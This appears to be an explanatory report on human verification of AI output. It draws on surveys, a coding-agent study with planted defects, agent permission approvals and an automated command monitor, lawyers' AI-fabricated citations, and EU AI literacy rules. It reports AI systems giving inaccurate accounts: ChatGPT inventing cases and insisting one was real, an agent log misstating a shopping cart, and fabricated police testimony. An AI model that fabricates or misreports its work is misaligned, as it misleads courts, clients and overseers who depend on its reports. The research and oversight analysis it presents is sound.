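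People also can't remember errors they never noticed. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of users said they had come across a hallucination and 14% were unsure. Of those who reported one, more than half said they recognized it by its poor content. Ryser and colleagues recommend that users draw on intuition to spot hallucinations, especially when they can't verify an answer. These recollections only weakly support that advice, because they would not include errors that looked convincing.

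### Sensible and risky shortcuts

Much of the selective checking that people describe is reasonable. A quarter of the German and Swiss users said they decide whether to verify based on what could go wrong. One said they were more likely to check if a mistake would matter more, if they knew too little to judge the answer, or if the answer seemed illogical. Some Americans said they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Someone who checks every figure for a client but no film suggestions may have a low overall rate of checking and still be using their time well.

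Checking only answers that look wrong is riskier. In Google's survey, 99 people (11%) said they check when a result seems suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they already know. The researchers warn that this could lead people to skip the check when an error is hard to spot. If only three of ten wrong answers look odd, someone who checks this way will never investigate the other seven. They may also overestimate how well the approach works, because every error they find is one that looked suspicious.

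Other people had stopped checking because the answers had usually been good. One American wrote that they had checked at first but become "more trusting" with time. This could be learned carelessness, but it would be sensible if the person's checks had shown that the AI was accurate enough for their purposes. The survey didn't record what the checks found, so its data can't be used to distinguish these cases.

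### The verification burden

People answering a survey can say they check AI output without having to do it. At work, checking takes time that they need to meet deadlines. One American explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, discusses this "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, a November 2026 essay republished by the Kansas Press Association.

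Feigh points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something. Someone checking an AI's draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it would take, so it is hard to know when to stop. This also makes survey answers hard to interpret. Two people can both say they checked a report when one glanced at the totals and the other spent an afternoon going through the sources.

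Finding an error creates more work, because the person has to correct it and check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI's suggestion when doing so took more effort. If the AI is usually right, most checks find no errors, and the person sees little benefit from the time spent.

Errors may be harder to notice when they are rare. Feigh compares checking AI output to screening bags at an airport, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of AI output, the benefit of a check falls faster than the error rate. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the chance that a check catches an existing error drops from 50% to 30%. If catching an error saves an hour, the longest worthwhile check falls by 88%, from three minutes to about 22 seconds, while the error rate falls by 80%.

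Checking is harder for some users than for others. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reports the answers of 129 participants in the company's online academy, who named a lack of subject expertise as the biggest barrier to checking. In Kenya and Nigeria, people who complained of slow loading or weak internet connections were somewhat less likely to verify (80.7% versus 87.2%). That difference could be due to chance, but Oyemike and colleagues point out that looking something up online depends on the same poor connection.

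Feigh traces the problem to the "responsibility-authority double bind" that the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which the machine makes many of the decisions in practice while a person remains responsible for the result. She argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must give them the time, training and authority to verify it. If workers lack time, a survey in which most say they check could mislead an employer into thinking they have enough.

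### Surveying and logging the same people

Researchers would have to survey people and log the same people's activity to measure how much they overstate their checking. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs, and Oyemike and colleagues suggest using traces such as keystrokes and the time a task takes. Chat logs alone would miss searches in other windows, so participants would have to agree to share their browser history and ideally a record of the other programs they use. Researchers would still have to ask about checks made by phone or against paper documents.

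The survey would have to use the same unit as the log. Researchers can't compare a "yes" to "Do you check AI output?" with a count of answers. They could ask, "Of the last ten AI answers you used at work, how many did you compare with another source?" If someone says seven and the log shows two, the difference is probably an error of memory or an attempt to look careful, since both figures count answers.

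Researchers should ask the survey questions after the logging period, because being asked about mistakes can make people more careful. After seeing the example of a hallucination in Ryser and colleagues' questionnaire, one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Logging may also make people check more, because they know researchers are watching, and the study would then underestimate how much checking they normally skip.

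Researchers would also need to know which answers were important. Suppose someone says they check "anything important", and the log shows that they checked 20 answers out of 100. The statement is accurate if those 20 include nearly all the answers that went to clients, but not if the person sent clients 40 answers and checked only five of them. Participants could rate the importance of each answer at the end of the day, before they learn which ones contained errors.

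Anthropic has asked users how they check AI output and has analysed conversations, and it could link the two for users who consented. Researchers have already compared people's beliefs about their own speed with records of it. In a randomised trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer when they used it.

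## Programmers reviewing a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 programmers using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code in a person's files by itself. They seeded some of the agent's work with errors, and collected self-reports and records of behaviour from the same programmers on the same tasks.

### Code that passes its checks

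Most of the participants rated their skill in Python, a programming language, as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote one function, for example to total members' bills or merge overlapping class times. The agent's first attempt was one of three kinds:

| | Agent's code | Supplied checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement | Pass |
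| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that explains the problem |

Participants met each kind once per round, over two rounds. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the list of requirements and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass the supplied checks before they could move on, but the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee correct code. So everyone received a general warning, as in the NASA and Berlin experiments.

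Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is how people rate their own work. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it.
- Behavioural oversight is what people do to evaluate the code, such as inspecting it, running tests or asking the agent about it.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

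The first two correspond to self-reported and observed checking. Effective oversight is a stricter measure than the detection rate because it requires a person to repair a defect as well as spot it. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%), and recognised four more but did not fix them.

The programmers were usually confident in the code they handed over. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so it was a poor guide to whether the defect was fixed.

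### A refund that disappeared

In the billing task, the agent had to work out a running total for each member. Approved charges should raise the total, refunds should lower it and cancelled charges should leave it alone. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, one can see which tests would expose this:

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
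|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

Only the last test gives a wrong total. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent in general terms to check its code, might not reveal the problem. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible because the requirements mention cancellations, but correct and faulty code give the same answer. To find the defect by testing, a person had to think of an input for which correct and faulty code would give different totals, work out the right total and compare it with the code's output. Someone who read the code closely could also have noticed that it never subtracted anything.

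This was the easiest of the six defects, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, in which the agent merged back-to-back classes as well as overlapping ones. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single class because the code used `<=` instead of `<`. Average confidence was 4.50 on the billing task and 4.08 on the class-merging task. Because the fix rate varied so much between defects, the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

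### Activity without evidence

Participants did something beyond running the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%). By tracing their messages, tests and edits, Dissanayake and colleagues found where each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts had stopped:

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
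| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In about four fifths of the failures, covered by the first three rows, people never produced evidence that could have shown them the defect. Many of them would still have looked careful in a log that only counted tests. The five who had the evidence but misread it were like the Berlin students who opened every reading and still repaired the wrong fault.

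One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalization, as the requirements said it should. They tested this, and the code failed. Others relied on the agent to think of such cases. One asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Having an agent write tests can help, but only if the person knows what the tests cover. If the agent has misunderstood what a refund is, for example, its tests may contain the same mistake, and the code will pass them.

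Working programmers rely on tests in similar ways. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI, so the tests tend to come with the code. Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct.

According to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), reading AI-written tests is not a dependable remedy. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Suppose a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are less than 1 apart. An AI-written assertion might skip every pair of equal numbers, when it should only skip comparing an entry with itself. For the list 3, 3, 9, it would then reject the correct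 answer, "yes".

In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions each. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Poor comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made people more confident than they were with no comment.

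Having an agent check its own work may not be safer, because agents can fail to act on evidence of their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record had already contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the records. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

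### Skill, time and self-assessment

Advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, so those who regularly gave work to agents had apparently not learned to catch such defects that way.

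Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also found that expertise was associated with success. It analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, passing tests could count as evidence of success. The faulty billing code also passed its tests, so this measure could count code with a silent defect as a success.

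Participants in the laboratory averaged 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on successful tasks, compared with 43% on failed ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed, mouse movement, heart rate and eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer who judged diligence by constant activity could easily pick out the wrong people.

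Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence ratings, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. When participants rated themselves more thorough on a task than they usually did, they had generally spent longer on it and run the code more often. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. People who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones.

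Some of this agreement arises because participants rated themselves after finishing, when anyone who had just found a hidden bug had good reason to feel thorough. The ratings might be less useful as a warning before the code is released.

### After seeing the results

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three pieces of code. Many discovered that code they had been happy with was wrong. In the next round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%.

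| Share of silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond those supplied | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Defect recognised | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Defect fixed | 27.8% | 51.4% |

People did not check more often, but their checks seem to have become more useful. They also interpreted the evidence better. Of the people who produced revealing evidence, four of fifteen failed to see what it meant in round 1, compared with one of twenty in round 2. After adjustment for task difficulty, the gains in recognising and fixing defects are unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in relevant checks could be.

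The feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Everyone received it, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just from practice with the software and the type of task. The feedback also partly revealed what the experiment was testing. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions, a suspicion most people don't have in ordinary work. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, although people had just learned how often their confidence had been misplaced.

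### After a visible failure

Visible failures seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people look harder and that a single success reassures them.

The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Fading alertness alone also wouldn't explain the size of the drop. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before a round's visible failure, so the rate should have returned to about 40% after a correct task, but it fell to 9%. The six people may have been weaker programmers or just unlucky.

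If the effect is real, it is much shorter than the one in Berlin, where students who had met an early failure were still checking more two hours later. People may have learned different things from the two kinds of failure. In Berlin, the operator had to discover that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. Here, the supplied checks caught the mistake and a comment explained it, which may have encouraged people to trust the checks the next time they passed. By contrast, the results shown between rounds showed people that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

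### Following an agent's steps

Agents also do tasks outside programming, and their makers usually display the steps taken so that people can review them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, even though the cart was open in the browser and held only two.

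The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the new display. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way, but it could have done so and still made a mistake in one of the steps.

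Following the agent can also draw attention away from everything else. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites designed to manipulate them, for example through hidden terms. They fell for fewer of these tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent, but they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

Experts may find the agent's evidence unsuitable and use other tools to check its work. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who used an agent to analyse their own images of tissue. To judge whether it had drawn the boundaries of cells correctly, they wanted to lay the boundaries over the original image and zoom in. None of the 75 charts and pictures the agent produced was interactive. Four scientists opened the data in a separate viewer, and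 one needed 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get a working view. The sessions showed how much work a proper check can take, but the researchers planted no errors, so they could not say how many the scientists missed.

### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can delete files or send a password to an outside server before anyone reviews its code, so many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Giri and Raina (2026) reported in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, approved 97.1% over one week.

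High approval rates don't show that people have stopped looking, because most requests are harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A user who approves 97% rejects 30, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none. The rates also leave out people who have switched the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off, as did 13.4% of Kiro sessions. Other users approve whole classes of command in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

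Anthropic ran a more informative test with 1,053 professional testers it hired for a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had a stake in this comparison. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The article does not include the number of safe commands the testers refused. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the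 dangerous commands.

People do far better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player stopped about two thirds of the threats. But about a third of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them. Some of their success also came from caution. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

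Users may approve requests carelessly because they are tired, but some requests also lack the information a careful reader would need to check them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 105 involved user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not given them enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever the file contains. The user has to open the file to find out what that is, and few people will do so when they get dozens of requests a day.

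Even programmers who know the risks approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could explain this difference.

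Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and developers who give their agents more freedom may run into more problems. But if awareness were enough to make people check, one would expect the opposite result. Developers who said they inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to let through four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and the reading of secret files.

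## Lawyers and fabricated citations

A lawyer who cites an invented case misleads a court and may have to explain it to a judge in public, whereas a developer who approves a dangerous command mostly puts their own or their employer's files at risk. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. Judges can fine lawyers who break the rule, reprimand them or remove them from the case.

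Checking is also unusually easy. A citation gives a volume and a page, so anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes whether the case exists. In the opening section's inequality, that makes c small and d close to 1. The press has covered invented citations since 2023, and the other side has a strong reason to look for them. If duty, knowledge and penalties were enough to make people check, lawyers should be among the most reliable checkers of AI output.

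### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge Kevin Castel's June 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Mata's lawyers responded.

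Steven Schwartz wrote the response, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz had always practised in New York's state courts and was not admitted to the federal one. Their firm's research service gave them limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then to provide case law, and then to show him more cases. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

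| 2023 | What the lawyers had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Excerpts from ChatGPT, but no full decisions | LoDuca read the filing for style, looked up none of the cases and signed |
| 15 March | A reply from Avianca, whose lawyers could not find most of the cases | LoDuca passed it on unread; Schwartz read it, and they withdrew nothing |
| 11–12 April | Court orders to produce the decisions | On 25 April they filed excerpts, and said they could not find one of the cases |
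| 4 May | An order for LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned | On 25 May Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases |

LoDuca said he had relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, but there is no evidence that he asked how Schwartz had done the research.

Schwartz did check some of the cases. He confirmed two on the firm's research service but couldn't find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up". His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before the first filing or only before the April one. Either way, he had evidence before the April filing that the case might not exist, but he discounted it.

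Reading the excerpt would also have raised doubts. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked. In May, he presented ChatGPT's replies as assurances that had misled him, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith. If the first account is true, the question may have been a sincere but useless check, like the consultants' requests that GPT-4 justify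 its analysis. If the second is true, it was not a check on the filing, because the court already had the fake cases.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as an author. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April. The firm had already arranged a compulsory course on AI, so he decided ordering more education would be "redundant".

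Ignorance could explain the first filing, since Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before. It is a much weaker excuse for lawyers who later filed fabricated citations.

### More than 2,300 decisions

In 2023, Simon Willison expected the publicity about fabricated citations to "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake. In May 2025, he called this expectation naive when writing about a database of court decisions that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin had begun compiling that spring (Willison, 2025). The database then contained 116 cases.

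The database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions from around the world. For a case to qualify, a court or tribunal must have found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

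Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases in May 2026. The legal AI vendor Vaquill recorded 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 2,334 as of late November. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think this is very many, "all things considered".

Most of these cases provide little evidence about trained professionals. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the database held 1,058 American cases at the start of June, and about 60% involved people representing themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no legal training and often no subscription to a legal database. That leaves roughly 420 American cases involving lawyers.

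### The chair of the AI subcommittee

One of the lawyers, Richard Rollo, had taught his colleagues about AI. He was a partner at the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger and chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and that more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Rollo was also leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and shorten the arguments in a brief he filed in January 2026.

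Rollo asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law.

According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, within a day Rollo admitted using AI, attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but kept the claims. It still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that company fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the company's. That idea appears nowhere in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

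Rollo knew the risk and had a written rule for handling it. Someone had carried out a citation check, so the firm's records would have shown that step as complete. But Rollo did not open the decisions himself and compare them with the brief. Will wrote that this duty is "nondelegable", and that a lawyer cannot fulfill it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

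The correction is harder to explain than the original brief. In Berlin and in the coding experiment, people generally checked better after they found out about an error. Rollo's opponents had given him a list of specific errors, but his correction still left false statements in place. He may have been in a hurry to correct the brief, and removing quotation marks is much quicker than rereading cases. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

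In November, the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. According to Brinsa, the court spared the firm because of its policy and training, and did not order Rollo to take another AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own. The judge in *Mata* also considered further training redundant.

### Signatures, deadlines and search results

Adding more lawyers does not guarantee that one of them will check the citations. In a patent dispute between Lexos Media and Overstock, the federal district court in Kansas found in February 2026 that all five of Lexos's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Each lawyer should have made a separate inquiry. The student crews in NASA's simulator also did no better in pairs than alone, perhaps for the same reason. The ruling is not evidence of how often a second signer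 catches a fabricated citation.

Deadlines also make checking harder. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in Delaware's federal court in November 2026. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Someone who gets a finished brief an hour before it is due can check that it makes sense but will struggle to look up every case it cites.

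Some people may not realise they are relying on a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report on a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent had come from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A rule to "verify anything from AI" is easy to break when the AI's answer appears above the ordinary search results.

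Other lawyers may know that ChatGPT invents cases but trust a specialised tool because it was made for them. Some legal research tools retrieve real documents before they write an answer, which is supposed to prevent fabrication. But UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers.

### What courts and the profession have tried

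In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to verify the output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, since a list of possible headings needs less checking than a list of precedents. But it leaves lawyers to decide how much to check, and they may be busy or overconfident.

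Some judges require litigants to certify their use of AI. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) imposed this requirement on a man representing himself after he filed a motion with false citations. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such orders, lists another from November 2025, in which a judge made a self-represented plaintiff certify any future use of AI even though there was no clear evidence of hallucinations in his filings. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules so that every filing must include verification that its legal authorities exist and are accurately cited.

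A certificate may remind people to check just before they file, when they can still correct mistakes. But it relies on lawyers to report their own checking, and they were already certifying their work by signing it. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the *Mata* filing was true and correct, without having read any of the cases it cited. A form with spaces for who opened each decision, and when, would be harder to sign without having checked them.

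The penalties vary widely. Will's order cites a 2025 ruling in Alabama, *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which a judge disqualified a lawyer from the case for "recklessness in the extreme". The federal district court in Delaware did not sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his AI errors quickly and taken full responsibility. Castel also put much of the blame on what Schwartz and LoDuca did after the other side had challenged the cases they had cited. Judges have good reason to reward candour, because it limits the harm to everyone else. But a lawyer who expects leniency after a prompt apology has less to fear from skipping the check. Even when a penalty is an effective deterrent, a lawyer who believes this particular brief is fine may still skip the check. In the study of airline pilots, making people accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

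Software can do some of the checking, and if it runs on every brief, the check doesn't depend on a lawyer suspecting an error. Charlotin has built a tool called PelAIkan that looks for invented references. Anyone can run three documents a month through it for free, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Checking that a case exists, however, catches only some errors. Castel lists twelve authorities cited in the fake *Varghese* decision. Six do not exist as cited, and the other six have correct names and citations but do not contain the quoted words or support the point. A tool that only confirmed citations would have passed the second six, along with the misdescribed *Perconti* decision in Rollo's brief. To catch these errors, a lawyer or a more capable tool has to compare the decision with what the brief claims about it.

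AI can fabricate evidence as well as legal citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a 2026 murder appeal. A citation checker would not have caught this, because the testimony had to be checked against the trial record.

Even the reference databases can briefly be wrong. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his opinion as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text and linked to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days. Both now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations.

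### The missing denominator

It is tempting to conclude from the growth of Charlotin's database that warnings and training have failed. The number of cases depends on four things, however, and training directly affects only one of them:

recorded cases = N × p × (1 − v) × r

Here N is the number of filings prepared with AI, p is the chance that the AI's draft contains a fabrication, v is the chance that the filer catches it, and r is the chance that an uncaught one ends up in the database. For that to happen, someone has to notice it, a court has to write about it and Charlotin has to find the decision. Training is meant to raise v. With invented numbers, and r fixed at one half, the count can easily mislead:

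| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Drafts with a fabrication | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (5%) | 800 (2%) |
| Share that filers catch | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Fabrications filed | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded cases | 250 | 300 | 200 |

In the second year, filers get much better at checking, but the number of recorded cases rises because more people use AI. The number falls in the third year because the AI makes fewer mistakes, even though filers go back to checking as little as before.

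The real count may now be falling for that second reason. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which would mean a lower p. The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because decisions take time to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must date from earlier quarters.

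Nobody knows N. *The New Pro Se*, a 2026 study of self-represented people in federal civil cases, finds that the complaints it flagged as appearing to be written with AI are substantially more likely to come from first-time filers. So AI use may be changing who goes to court as well as how they write. There is no reliable figure for r either. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. A fake citation is probably less likely to be discovered when the opponent can't afford a lawyer to look it up.

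Fake citations that lawyers catch before filing also don't appear in court decisions. At Rollo's firm, more than 200 people had taken the training and one is known to have filed a bad brief. The others may all have checked their work, or some may have skipped the check and been lucky. The case therefore can't show that the training had no effect, but it does show that a trained lawyer can fail to check despite a duty to do so, a written policy and the threat of a penalty.

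A better way to measure the problem is to check citations whether or not anyone has complained about them, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references, and finds that journals and preprint sites catch only a fraction of such errors. Researchers could audit a random sample of court filings in the same way, then compare firms that introduced a compulsory course early with similar firms that introduced it later.

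Such an audit would measure what lawyers file, so a firm with better AI would appear to have better checkers. To measure v directly, a firm could seed internal drafts with fake citations and misdescribed real cases, record who opened the decisions, and remove any remaining errors before filing. It should use both kinds of error because a lawyer who reliably catches fake cases may still miss a real case that the draft misdescribes.

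## European law and workplace training that count on vigilant users

European lawmakers have tried to act before mistakes happen, while American judges usually step in after a lawyer has filed an invented citation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required employers to improve their staff's understanding of AI and required makers of high-risk systems to equip people to oversee them. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI softened the employers' duty and postponed the makers' duty.

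### Article 4: AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to organisations that develop AI systems or use them at work, including those that only give their staff a chatbot. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording that replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

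A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means". An employer still has to do something, but doesn't have to show that it worked. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains in its preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

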